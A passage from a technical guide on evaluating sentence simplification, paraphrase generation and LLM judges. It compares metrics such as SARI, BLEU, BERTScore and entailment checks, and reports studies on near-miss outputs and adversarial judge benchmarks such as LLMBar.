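The ferry example favours truncation because the reference changes the end of the sentence. If the reference had kept "mechanical failure", cutting those words would have lowered the score. In *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification*, Ryan, Naous and Xu (2023) tested truncation on 27 data sets in 12 languages by removing the last 20% of words from every sentence. Truncation had a higher SARI than copying on 25 of them. Ryan and colleagues explain that truncation balances keeping and deleting, two of the three things SARI measures.

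The length of the n-grams probably also helps a system that cuts the end of the sentence. If a human writer changes one word, every four-word sequence containing it disappears from the reference. The system then gets credit for deleting those sequences, even if most of their words should have stayed.

In *A New Dataset and Empirical Study for Sentence Simplification in Chinese*, Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) ran the same two baselines on a new data set called CSS. (They aren't the Yang team that studied variants of instructions.) The last row of the table comes from their study, and the other rows come from Ryan and colleagues. The Chinese SARI scores are calculated on characters instead of words.

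| Data set | Copy, BLEU | Truncation, BLEU | Copy, SARI | Truncation, SARI | Best trained model, SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, English Wikipedia | 92.81 | 88.11 | 20.73 | 29.66 | 42.77 |
| CLEAR, French medical texts | 55.00 | 45.10 | 23.73 | 32.17 | 35.37 |
| Newsela, Spanish news | 58.18 | 43.06 | 24.21 | 31.64 | 35.36 |
| Simpitiki, Italian Wikipedia | 95.23 | 74.48 | 32.45 | 32.00 | 24.27 |
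| German news | 7.29 | 7.13 | 5.61 | 17.69 | 31.58 |
| CSS, Chinese | 88.77 | 76.36 | 29.08 | 32.95 | 37.57 |

A SARI of 31 would be an excellent result on the German news set, but on Simpitiki it would be lower than the score for leaving the text unchanged. On ASSET, the best model scores 13 points higher than truncation, a gap that is hard to explain by cutting alone. On the French and Spanish sets the gap is less than four points, so SARI gives much weaker evidence that the model simplified anything.

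In Chinese, GPT-3.5 without examples scored 31.95 on SARI, below truncation, though its simplifications may not have been worse than sentences with their ends cut off. With five examples from the same annotators, it scored 39.32. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 and the annotators simplified Chinese sentences in different ways, and a low SARI score can reflect a different style as well as a failure.

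The opposite error is more serious when counting near misses. The researchers asked people to rate the simplicity of outputs from three of the trained models on a scale of 1 to 5.

| System | SARI | Simplicity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 46.72 | 3.88 |
| Model trained on a few human examples | 37.57 | 1.66 |
| Model trained on automatically built sentence pairs | 36.27 | 2.76 |
| Model trained on translated English examples | 36.02 | 1.59 |

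The model with the best SARI mostly repeated the original sentences with very few changes. It scored more than eight points above the copy baseline, but people didn't find its outputs simpler. Scoring above the baselines therefore doesn't show that a model did the task, though a score below them is a good reason to inspect it.

### Use readability formulas with care

Readability formulas need no references. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

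grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The copied ferry sentence has 10 words and 18 syllables, which gives a grade of 9.55. The simplification scores 2.48, which reflects a real improvement. But the truncation scores 5.23, more than four school grades below the copy, though all it does is cut two long words and leave the sentence unfinished. Alva-Manchego and colleagues warn that short sentences get good scores even when they are ungrammatical or have lost their meaning.

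The formula still has some use despite this weakness. In the tests by Sulem and colleagues, lower grade levels had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.67 with human ratings of simplicity, compared with 0.26 to 0.52 for SARI. These figures are based on 7 to 12 sets of outputs, and among systems that didn't split sentences, those with lower grade levels tended to preserve meaning less well. It makes sense to compare each output's grade level with that of its own input. Someone should read any output whose grade level hasn't fallen, and the evaluator still needs to check that the others preserve the meaning, for example with an entailment classifier.

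The formula also works only for English, so Yang and colleagues left it out of their study. They found no good equivalent for Chinese.

### Read what the model changed

Scores for whole sentences don't show which changes helped. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduces SALSA, a method in which people judge each edit. An annotator marks every insertion, deletion, substitution, reordering, sentence split and change of structure, and records whether each leaves the output with less, more, different or the same information. Each edit then falls into one of 21 types of success, failure or trivial change, and the annotator rates how much a success helped or an error hurt, from 1 to 3.

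Six trained students produced about 19,000 annotations on 840 simplifications by models and people. Errors made up 16% of the models' edits. The error rate was 9% for GPT-3.5 with a few examples, the best model in the main comparison, and 6% for human writers.

Some edits did no damage but didn't simplify the text. GPT-3.5 paraphrased more often than people did, and many of its paraphrases were unnecessary. For example, it replaced "said on social media" with "reported on social media". This edit would still improve the score on a metric that measures distance from the input. An output that contains only edits like this is a near-copy in the working list of types.

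The T5 models in the study, which the researchers had trained on pairs of Wikipedia sentences, made very few changes. An error rate per edit can't reveal this problem, since a model that copies everything makes no edits and so no errors. Heineman and colleagues therefore also report edit coverage:

edit coverage = (length of the edit in the input + length of the edit in the output) / (length of the input + length of the output)

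An output that copies its input has a total coverage of zero. By this measure, human edits were longer and more effective than those of GPT-3.5, which made more edits but often changed only single words.

Marking edits in this much detail is less reliable, because annotators didn't always agree on which words belonged to an edit. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for deletions, 0.66 for sentence splits, 0.53 for paraphrases, 0.25 for changes of structure and 0.12 for moved words. Heineman and colleagues argue that many overlapping edits have more than one correct reading. That may be true, but counts of the rarer types then depend on who marked them.

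In *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, Wu and Arase (2024) criticise SALSA for this inconsistency and use seven error types instead. Three are repetition, invented content and unclear references to people or things. The other four come from dividing both altered meaning and "lack of simplicity" into problems of wording and problems of structure. Annotators judge the effect of a change, so they don't need training in linguistics.

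Lack of simplicity was included as an error type because GPT-3.5, in a preliminary check, often replaced an expression with a harder one. In the working list, a sentence that becomes harder as a whole goes under "wrong direction", while a single hard word in an otherwise simpler sentence is an ordinary flaw. Wu and Arase found that GPT-4 made fewer errors than Control-T5, a leading trained model, and preserved meaning better, though it struggled to find simpler words. They also found that automatic metrics detected large differences in quality but weren't sensitive enough for GPT-4's generally good outputs.

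Their preparation for the test is another reason to be cautious about SARI. They tried 15 prompts on each of three data sets, and the best prompt scored between 3.6 and 8.3 points higher than the worst. The best prompts always described the data set's style, such as rewording or deleting phrases. A model can therefore gain several points by learning what the reference writers tended to do.

An evaluator who only needs a near-miss rate can use a simpler method than either scheme. For each pair of texts, someone who would plausibly need the simplification answers two questions: is the output easier to read than the input, and does it mean the same? An output that copies the input fails the first question, so copies don't need their own error type. The longer schemes are more useful afterwards, for finding out what went wrong.

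### Score each operation when the instruction has two

*Translate or Simplify First*, by Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026), tests how well models both translate and simplify text in English and French. It has a separate error type for outputs that a model translated but didn't simplify. The researchers compared five ways of prompting. One was a direct prompt to simplify the text in the target language. The other four named the two operations in either order, within one prompt or in two consecutive prompts.

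The error analysis covers 500 English outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers took 50 French medical texts and 50 from French Wikipedia, and ran each through all five methods. The table gives the number of errors per 100 outputs.

| Method | Failure to simplify | Added information | Reversed meaning | Error carried over from the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Translate, then simplify (one prompt) | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
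| Simplify, then translate (one prompt) | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Translate, then simplify (two prompts) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Simplify, then translate (two prompts) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

A model that translates first has a text in the target language before it starts to simplify. With a direct prompt, translation alone changes almost every word, which may make it easier for the model to stop without simplifying. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the difference between the methods is uncertain. If both methods were equally likely to fail, all five failures would come from the same method about 6% of the time. The true failure rate for the direct prompt could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

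The annotators judged each output against a reference, which may not be simple itself. In the paper's example of a failure to simplify, neither text is simple. The model's output about alcohol and driving begins "Because of decreased vigilance", the reference begins "due to the reduced alertness", and both contain the phrase "attention is drawn to the risks associated with driving a vehicle". Comparing the output with a plain translation of the source would avoid this problem.

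The method that simplified least again usually scored highest on BLEU. Across five models and five data sets, the direct prompt had the highest BLEU in 21 of 25 comparisons and the lowest reading-ease score in 18. One of the two translate-first methods had the best reading ease in 23. Human ratings of GPT-3.5's outputs also put the direct prompt last for simplicity, although the raters agreed only weakly (kappa 0.22). The direct prompt removed the least information, so someone who needs every detail of a medical text might still prefer it.

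Dahan and colleagues scored newer models automatically but didn't count how often those models failed to simplify. The next table gives the average Flesch-Kincaid grade of the English versions of the French medical texts.

| Model | Direct | Translate, then simplify (one prompt) | Translate, then simplify (two prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 12.92 | 11.07 | 11.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.68 | 8.80 | 8.64 |
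| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.09 | 11.44 | 9.53 |

None of the prompts set a target grade, so the models didn't miss one. But if a hospital had wanted leaflets at grade 8, every average in the table would be too high. Medical terms account for some of the excess, because the formula penalises long words even when there is no shorter alternative.

The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the order of the operations. When the researchers changed the direct prompt from "simplify" to a request to rewrite the text in simple language, GPT-5.4-Nano's average grade on the same texts fell from 12.92 to 11.3. Telling the model that it was an expert writing for readers without specialist knowledge lowered the grade only to 12.2.

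The grades would be easier to interpret alongside those of the same texts translated without simplification, which serve as the copy baseline for this task. The two-prompt method already produces this translation in its first step, so an evaluator can save it, calculate its grade, and see how much the simplification step contributed to the final score.

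## Check whether a paraphrase rewords and keeps the meaning

Unlike a simplification, which can reuse most of the input text as long as the result is easier to read, a paraphrase has to say the same thing in a different way. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists two criteria for a good paraphrase: similar meaning and different wording. An output can fully meet one criterion and still fail, as when it copies the input unchanged or uses entirely different words to say something unrelated.

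### Score wording and meaning separately

Divergence measures how much the output differs from the input in wording and structure. A simple version is normalised edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer text. A common test of meaning preservation is entailment in both directions, which means that each text must be true whenever the other is.

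The table applies both tests to invented paraphrases of "The doctor left the island before the ferry stopped."

| Output | Edit distance | Input entails output | Output entails input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor left the island before the ferry stopped. | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| The doctor left the island after the ferry stopped. | 0.11 | No | No |
| The doctor left the island. | 0.44 | Yes | No |
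| The ferry stopped before the doctor left the island. | 0.78 | No | No |
| The ferry stopped after the doctor left the island. | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Honey keeps for years in a sealed jar. | 1.00 | No | No |

Only the fifth output is a good paraphrase. The fourth differs from it by one word and has the same edit distance, but it reverses the order of events. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the opposite example: "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same but share no words.

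Each output has to both keep the meaning and change the wording. Suppose a model returns 50 exact copies and 50 sentences about other things. It scores 50% on each test but hasn't produced a single paraphrase. Some metrics combine the two criteria in one number. *SMCLM* (2025), for example, uses BERT-iBLEU, which rewards similar meaning and penalises similar wording. An evaluator can't tell from a low combined score whether the model copied the text or changed its meaning, so it's better to keep the separate scores as well.

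More divergence in wording isn't always better. Shen and colleagues found almost no correlation between edit distance and people's ratings among candidate paraphrases that were about equally close to the input in meaning. They suggest that people mark down a paraphrase that barely changes the input but don't give extra credit once the wording is different enough. This supports setting a minimum divergence instead of rewarding the largest.

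### Compare embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. To compare two sentences, a program can calculate the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

BERTScore, introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, does this for tokens instead of whole sentences. A language model produces an embedding for every token, taking the surrounding words into account. The program then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. For an input x with k tokens and an output y with m tokens:

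P = (1/m) × Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j)

R = (1/k) × Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore's precision (P) averages each output token's similarity to its closest input token, and its recall (R) averages each input token's similarity to its closest output token. Synonyms therefore raise the score, whereas BLEU counts only exact matches. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence shares more words with the reference.

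An exact copy of the input gets a perfect BERTScore, since every token matches itself. Shen and colleagues call this an obvious flaw in a paraphrase metric. They found that BERTScore still agreed with human ratings better than word-matching metrics did, but only moderately. On English tweets, its best correlation was 0.49, compared with −0.10 to −0.12 for BLEU. The metrics also agreed less with human ratings as outputs moved further from the input.

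Word order is another weakness. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a data set of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most or all of their words but don't always mean the same thing. One pair is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", and another is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The researchers made some pairs by swapping words of the same type and others by translating sentences into German and back. Five people then judged whether each pair had the same meaning.

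"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" tests several metrics on PAWS pairs and on ordinary question pairs from Quora. The table gives the probability that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Ordinary pairs | PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore | 0.761 | 0.685 |
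| Classifier trained on Quora pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| Classifier trained on Quora and PAWS pairs | – | 0.831 |

BERTScore's performance dropped the least of the three metrics, but it still ranked nearly a third of the PAWS comparisons wrongly. The classifier trained only on Quora pairs had 33% accuracy on PAWS, which is worse than guessing and about what it would have scored by calling every pair a paraphrase. It had probably learned to rely on shared words, because about 80% of the Quora pairs with identical words are paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy to 85%. An evaluator can test a meaning check on a few dozen pairs like those in PAWS before trusting it.

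### Test entailment in both directions

Entailment classifiers address part of this problem because they estimate whether one sentence follows from another instead of how similar the two are. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) defines paraphrases as sentences that entail each other. Checking both directions matters because a sentence that drops a detail, such as "The doctor left the island" in the table above, still follows from the original but does not entail it.

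Nighojkar and Licato paid people up to a dollar for each sentence that meant the same as a given one but was worded differently. They used a classifier to check entailment and BLEURT, a learned similarity metric, to check that the wording had changed enough. They also trained T5, a small language model, on the same task.

| Writer | Attempts | Passed entailment both ways | Also different enough |
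|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,007 | 64.6% | 53.1% |
| T5 | 62,986 | 59.6% | 6.1% |

T5's outputs passed the entailment test almost as often as the people's did, but about 90% of the T5 outputs that passed were too close to the original. The comparison is rough, partly because T5 and the people didn't work from exactly the same sentences. T5 also had up to 50 attempts at each sentence and stopped once one succeeded, so the hardest sentences count most in its results.

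A strict entailment test can also reject acceptable paraphrases. Wahle points out that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are equivalent in many situations, although the second doesn't entail the first. Classifiers make mistakes too, so someone should read a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs.

### VWEN: light and heavy paraphrases

*VWEN* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of a small Vietnamese model, is the most detailed recent test that scores both criteria. Nguyen fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen model in the wrong-answer tests described earlier, to make a light or heavy paraphrase on request.

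The divergence score, D, combines two distances. One counts edits to syllables, which have spaces between them in written Vietnamese. The other compares dependency trees, which are diagrams of how the words in a sentence relate. Replacing a word with a synonym usually doesn't change the tree, but moving the cause to the front of a sentence does. Nguyen converts each distance to a percentile using a sample of reference pairs, then averages the two percentiles. An output with more syllable edits than 60% of the reference pairs and a larger tree distance than 30% of them has a D of (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45.

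A light paraphrase must have a D of 0.205 or less, and a heavy one must have a D of at least 0.435. To pass the meaning check, an output must score at least 0.80 for entailment in each direction. An output counts as a success only if it passes the meaning check and its D is in the requested range.

Nguyen compared the untrained base model with versions trained on different data. Two versions used ViSP, a large collection of Vietnamese paraphrases in which only 0.2% of the inputs are questions. The other four used a mixed pool that included question paraphrases. The filtered, selected and multi-task sets contained only paraphrases that had passed an entailment filter. The last column shows the share of questions that each model paraphrased as statements.

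| Training data | Light success | Heavy success | Heavy, meaning kept | Question became statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.904 | 0.084 | 0.688 | 22.6% |
| 8,000 random pairs | 0.664 | 0.540 | 0.856 | Under 1% |
| 7,793 filtered pairs | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.892 | Under 1% |
| 7,854 filtered pairs, selected for variety | 0.808 | 0.644 | 0.920 | Under 1% |
| 7,087 examples of seven tasks (VWEN) | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.920 | Under 1% |
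| ViSP, 24,000 examples seen | 0.749 | 0.459 | 0.865 | 16.4–26.2% |
| ViSP, 56,000 examples seen | 0.756 | 0.528 | 0.876 | 21.9% |

The base model has the best light score and by far the worst heavy score. The light range has no minimum amount of change, so a copy counts as a success. When asked for a light and a heavy paraphrase of "In which year did the Sui dynasty collapse?", the base model returned the question unchanged both times, which passed as light and failed as heavy. Giving every input both instructions, as Nguyen did, makes the copying detectable.

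Setting a small minimum for D could rule out acceptable light edits, because some of VWEN's scored only 0.01. A script that looks for exact copies, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, is safer. Someone can then read the outputs with the fewest changes.

Overall success rates also hide a difference between kinds of input. VWEN beat the first ViSP model on heavy paraphrases by about 15 points, both for questions and for other sentences. The second ViSP model, which was given more examples, trailed by only five points on other sentences, a gap that could be chance. It was still ten points behind on questions, a weakness that a test set without questions would not have shown.

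Training only on paraphrases also made models paraphrase when they were asked to do something else. One test asked whether two sentences meant the same, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. The base model always gave a valid answer and was right 75% of the time. The models trained only on paraphrases gave no valid answer in 71–74% of cases, because they reworded the question instead. This is task substitution, the reverse of answering a question that should be paraphrased. Their accuracy was only 14–17%, mostly because invalid answers counted as wrong. When they did answer, they were right slightly more than half the time. VWEN, whose training data included this task, scored 93%.

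The comparison uses the same ranges of D for scoring that Nguyen used to choose most of the training data from the mixed pool, so it may favour the models trained on that data. Most versions were trained only once, and nobody compared the outputs of the different models by hand. Neither score measures fluency. The study covers only one small model in one language, with thinking turned off, so its rates don't predict how often a large assistant would make the same mistakes.

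### Read the questions behind the scores

The outputs in the next table show how a near miss can pass. All of them respond to requests for a heavy paraphrase, and the English versions are translations. "ViSP" means the model trained on 24,000 examples, except in the last row, where it means the one trained on 56,000. The last column adds a simple form check that Nguyen proposes but doesn't include in the scores. It requires the output to be a question if the input is one. A script could check this by looking for a final question mark, as in the translation test described earlier.

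| Input | Model | Output | D | Meaning check | Success | Form check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a person holds the office of monarch, what restrictions do they face? | Base | When someone holds a monarchy, their power and freedom are limited. | 0.76 | Fail | No | Fail |
| | ViSP | When a person holds the office of monarch, their power is restricted. | 0.02 | Pass | No | Fail |
| | VWEN | Which restrictions will face the person holding the office of monarch? | 0.85 | Pass | Yes | Pass |
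| Where are diamonds mined? | Base | Where are diamonds mined? | 0.00 | Pass | No | Pass |
| | ViSP | Where are diamonds found? | 0.08 | Pass | No | Pass |
| | VWEN | Which place is the location where diamonds are mined? | 0.69 | Pass | Yes | Pass |
| Which army corps was the main force in the struggle against the French? | Base | An army was central to the war with the French, and this question raises a key issue: which army was the main force? | 0.84 | Pass | Yes | Pass |
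| | ViSP | Which army corps was the main force in the war against the French? | 0.51 | Pass | Yes | Pass |
| | VWEN | Which army corps was the main force in the fight against the French? | 0.63 | Pass | Yes | Pass |
| Why does training in hot and humid conditions make the body lose more water? | ViSP | Hot, humid conditions are ideal for losing water, so training in them can lead to dehydration. | 0.82 | Pass | Yes | Fail |

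The ViSP model's monarchy output answers the question instead of paraphrasing it, but it passes the meaning check. It fails overall only because D is too low for a heavy paraphrase, and it would have counted as a success if the request had been for a light one. D is tiny because Vietnamese puts the question word where the answer would go, so the model mainly had to replace "what" with "power". English usually needs more rearranging to turn a question into an answer, so the same failure might look different in English.

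The second ViSP model turned 21.9% of questions into statements, and 68% of those statements passed the meaning check. That is about 84 of 562 requests, or 15%. The pass rate for such statements was 60–64% for the first ViSP model and 38% for the base model. One likely reason these statements pass is that entailment depends on truth and a question is neither true nor false, so it's unclear what the classifier's score for a question means.

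The form check catches both monarchy statements and the answer about dehydration. Only the dehydration answer changes from a success to a failure, because the monarchy statements had already failed for other reasons. The check is still useful for all three, since it shows what kind of mistake the model made.

The form check misses the base model's output about the army, which comments on the question before repeating part of it and happens to end with a question mark. This output passes every automatic check in the table. The three checks cover different failures. The form check also misses the copied diamond question, which the divergence score catches, and it wouldn't catch a question with the wrong meaning. In another output for the last input, VWEN asked what prevents water loss during training, and the meaning check correctly rejected it.

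The form check can also reject a good paraphrase. "Tell me where diamonds are mined" is a request for the same information but has no question mark, and some people leave the mark out of real questions. It is therefore better to use the check to choose outputs for someone to read than to fail them automatically. The reader can check whether every good answer to the output would also answer the input. A riverbed that nobody mines could be a correct answer to "Where are diamonds found?" but not to "Where are diamonds mined?", so even replacing "mined" with "found" changes the question slightly.

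The check is most useful for large jobs. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of almost every question in a set of 53,966. If 1% of the paraphrases in a job that size were statements instead of questions, there would be about 2,700 of them, far too many to find by spot checks.

### Ask for a particular kind of change

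Some studies tell the model how to reword the sentence, which makes it easier to see whether it followed the instruction. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on ten kinds of change, such as a new word order or a synonym. Fifteen trained students judged 500 outputs from five prompting methods, one of which used a fine-tuned version of the model.

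The model was best at changing word order and rewording a whole idea, succeeding 82% of the time at each. It succeeded only 38% of the time when it had to change how clauses fit together, and 34% of the time at "synthetic/analytic substitution", which replaces a single word with a phrase or the reverse. Prompts with a worked example of the reasoning succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the fine-tuned version.

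About 200 of the 500 outputs failed. The model made the wrong kind of change in 60% of these failures, returned an identical sentence in 21.3%, and produced nonsense in 9.9%. Only 17% of the outputs with the wrong kind of change altered the meaning, so most of them were still paraphrases.

Whether those outputs are near misses depends on the instruction. "Paraphrase this by changing the word order" is still a complete task without "by changing the word order", so a synonym swap breaks a constraint but still performs the task, and isn't a near miss. "Put this sentence in the passive" has no separate constraint to remove, so a synonym swap would be a near miss. If we treat the instruction as a paraphrase task with a constraint, the near misses are mainly the copies and the changed meanings, together roughly 13% of all 500 outputs. The figure is approximate because only one person labelled most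 outputs. On a few test items that everyone labelled, the labellers agreed closely on whether the meaning was the same (kappa 0.92) but less on why an output had failed (0.61).

Smaller models do worse on these requests. Luebbers (2025), in *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation*, had people check Llama 3.1 8B's outputs on 260 sentences. Only 8% made the requested change and kept the meaning. Training on examples raised this to 54%, and further training on human preferences to 57%. The first gain is clearly real, but a three-point gain on 260 sentences could easily be chance. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE again correlated only weakly with people's rankings (below 0.3).

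### Tests of larger models

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the most comparable test of larger models in *Say It Another Way*. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for up to five versions of each sentence and had people check 4,452 outputs. A valid output had to make the requested change and no other, keep the meaning and sound natural.

| Requested change | GPT-4o, valid | DeepSeek-V3.1, valid | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
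|---|---|---|---|
| More formal style | 92.1% | 88.7% | 0.79 and 0.75 |
| Different prepositions | 82.2% | 65.0% | 0.76 and 0.92 |
| Synonyms | 76.7% | 62.3% | 0.23 and 0.16 |
| African American English | 71.9% | 75.8% | 0.45 and 0.59 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33.4% | 38.5% | 0.51 and 0.33 |

The last row shows that these models could also make the wrong change. One GPT-4o output replaced "stayed behind" with "remained" and rearranged the next sentence, but didn't make the requested change between active and passive. About 38% of GPT-4o's outputs for this request and 41% of DeepSeek's failed because they didn't follow the instruction. Another 21% of GPT-4o's outputs and 11% of DeepSeek's changed the meaning.

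These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Many sentences have only one natural passive form, so asking for up to five versions encourages the model to alter something else. A correct passive with one unnecessary synonym also counted as a failure. GPT-4o produced at least one valid version for 60% of sentences, and DeepSeek did so for 76%.

The models rarely returned a sentence unchanged. GPT-4o did so for 9.9% of the sentences it was asked to put into African American English, but otherwise neither model exceeded 1.4%. The prompts allowed this if the sentence already fitted the request or, for some types, if no suitable change was possible. Even a small edit could change the meaning, as when DeepSeek changed a candidate "for a software company" to one "from a software company".

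Chataigner and colleagues also tried to replace the human checks with automatic ones. They required a sentence-embedding similarity above 0.75 instead of using BERTScore or ROUGE-L, because changing the cut-off for those two made little difference to the results. The filter also checked for natural wording and the requested change. People agreed with 93% of the outputs it accepted for formal style, but only 43% for changes between active and passive.

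The hand-checked inputs in this study were descriptions, so they don't show how often a large model answers a question it was asked to paraphrase. DIM-Bench is more relevant because GPT-4o was among the models that often failed to reword questions in it, but the models it tested date from 2024. To measure this in a current model, an evaluator can use the pairs of questions and plain statements suggested earlier, ask for a light and a heavy paraphrase of each, and apply the divergence, meaning and form checks to every output.

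## Use people or language models as judges

Scripts can catch exact copies, wrong languages and missing question marks, but many near misses need a reader who compares the output with the instruction. That reader can be a person or an LLM judge, such as the one that answered yes-or-no questions for DIM-Bench. Either can mistake a near miss for a correct output, so an evaluator should test a judge on some near misses before relying on its verdicts.

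### Compare two outputs or judge one at a time

In pairwise judging, the judge receives an instruction and two outputs and picks the better one. In single-output judging, the judge scores one output or answers a question about it.

Pairwise judging can't produce a near-miss rate, because one output wins even if both are near misses. Suppose one model copies all 100 inputs and another comments on all 100, so neither ever does the task. One of them could still win 90 comparisons. Single-output judging gives every output its own verdict, so an evaluator can count the failures.

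With either method, a polished answer to a slightly different request is hard to reject, because nothing in it looks wrong and it is often more detailed than the correct answer. For example, a judge can reject a clear English comment on the ferry sentence only by checking it against the user's request for a French translation.

### Test judges with answers to a neighbouring instruction

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a benchmark for judges built around this problem. It has 419 pairs of outputs, and only one output in each pair follows the instruction. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing collections of human preferences, and the researchers edited them until one output was clearly better. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong output is meant to look good.

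Researchers who hadn't built the pairs judged a sample of 80, two to each pair. The two judges agreed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 63% and 66% in two earlier data sets, where people often had to choose between equally good answers.

The largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. For an instruction I from a data set D, the method looks for a neighbouring instruction I′:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

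Here, sim is the cosine similarity of the two instructions' embeddings, and ε is an upper limit on it. The method picks the most similar instruction within that limit. If the limit were 0.90 and three candidates scored 0.95, 0.84 and 0.30, it would pick the one with 0.84. The candidate with 0.95 might be the same request in other words, so its answer could be correct for both instructions.

In one pair, the original instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with a side length of 4, and the neighbour asks how to calculate a cube's surface area. A weak model answered the original with 144, which the researchers corrected to 96. The pair's wrong output is the data set's existing answer to the neighbour, which explains the general formula, 6s², but gives no number. The existing answers came from people or stronger models, so they tend to be better written than the correct outputs.

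The other adversarial subsets use different methods. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction, for example by changing "smaller fish to fry" to "bigger fish to fry". For GPTOut, it wrote an answer that looked helpful but wasn't. The researchers wrote the Manual pairs themselves. The table shows how often the June 2023 version of GPT-4 picked the right output. Guessing would score 50%.

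| Subset | Pairs | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules, criteria and a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | 64.2% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 92 | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| Manual | 46 | 75.0% | 80.4% | 83.7% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 only had to choose the better output. With the rules, it had to check first whether an output carried out the instruction, and only then consider qualities such as helpfulness and detail. Under the rules, an output also shouldn't contain more or less than the user asked for. For the last column, GPT-4 first wrote its own answer to the instruction, to use as a reference, and up to three questions about what a good output needed.

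Writing a reference may help because it makes the judge work out what the instruction requires. In an extra test, the instructions asked for sums in base 9. With the rules alone, GPT-4 picked the right answer 21.3% of the time, perhaps because it was checking the sums in base 10. When it first wrote its own criteria and reference, it scored 93.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help on Neighbor pairs (75.0%, compared with 78.7% for the rules alone). Zeng and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often favoured the better-looking output.

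They ran each comparison twice, with the outputs in both orders. Their accuracy and agreement figures are enough to work out what happened to the 134 Neighbor pairs:

| Judge and prompt | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 79 | 41 | 14 |
| GPT-4, rules | 101 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4, rules, criteria and a reference | 111 | 16 | 7 |
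| ChatGPT, plain | 6 | 92 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain | 17 | 100 | 17 |

Swapping the order of the outputs identifies only the pairs in the last column. It doesn't catch the 41 pairs, almost a third of the subset, where GPT-4 with the plain prompt preferred the wrong output in both orders.

ChatGPT's accuracy of 17.9% is far below chance, and much of this is due to how the researchers selected the pairs. They collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from ChatGPT-based judges and dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right, which left pairs that ChatGPT tended to misjudge. Llama 2 wasn't used in the selection but still scored only 19.0%, so other weak judges misjudge these pairs too. The selection also removed the easiest pairs, so GPT-4 would probably score higher than its 64.2% on ordinary near misses.

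Single-output judging had the same problem. When GPT-4 scored each output separately from 0 to 9 with a plain prompt, it gave the correct output the higher score in 64 Neighbor pairs, gave the wrong one the higher score in 27, and tied the other 43. With the rules, criteria and a reference, it scored the correct output higher in 108 pairs and the wrong one higher in 14, with 12 ties.

### Check how newer judges do

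*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Some were general language models and others were reward models, which are trained to score outputs. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 88.7%.

With every adversarial pair weighted equally, GPT-4 had scored 71.2% with the plain prompt, 81.0% with the rules, and 84.5% when it also used its own criteria and reference. The newer prompt's score is almost eight points above the 81.0%, which is the closest comparison because both prompts put following the instruction first. Two people agreed on 95% of a sample of adversarial pairs, so the best judge is still about six points short, although agreement between people isn't quite the same as accuracy.

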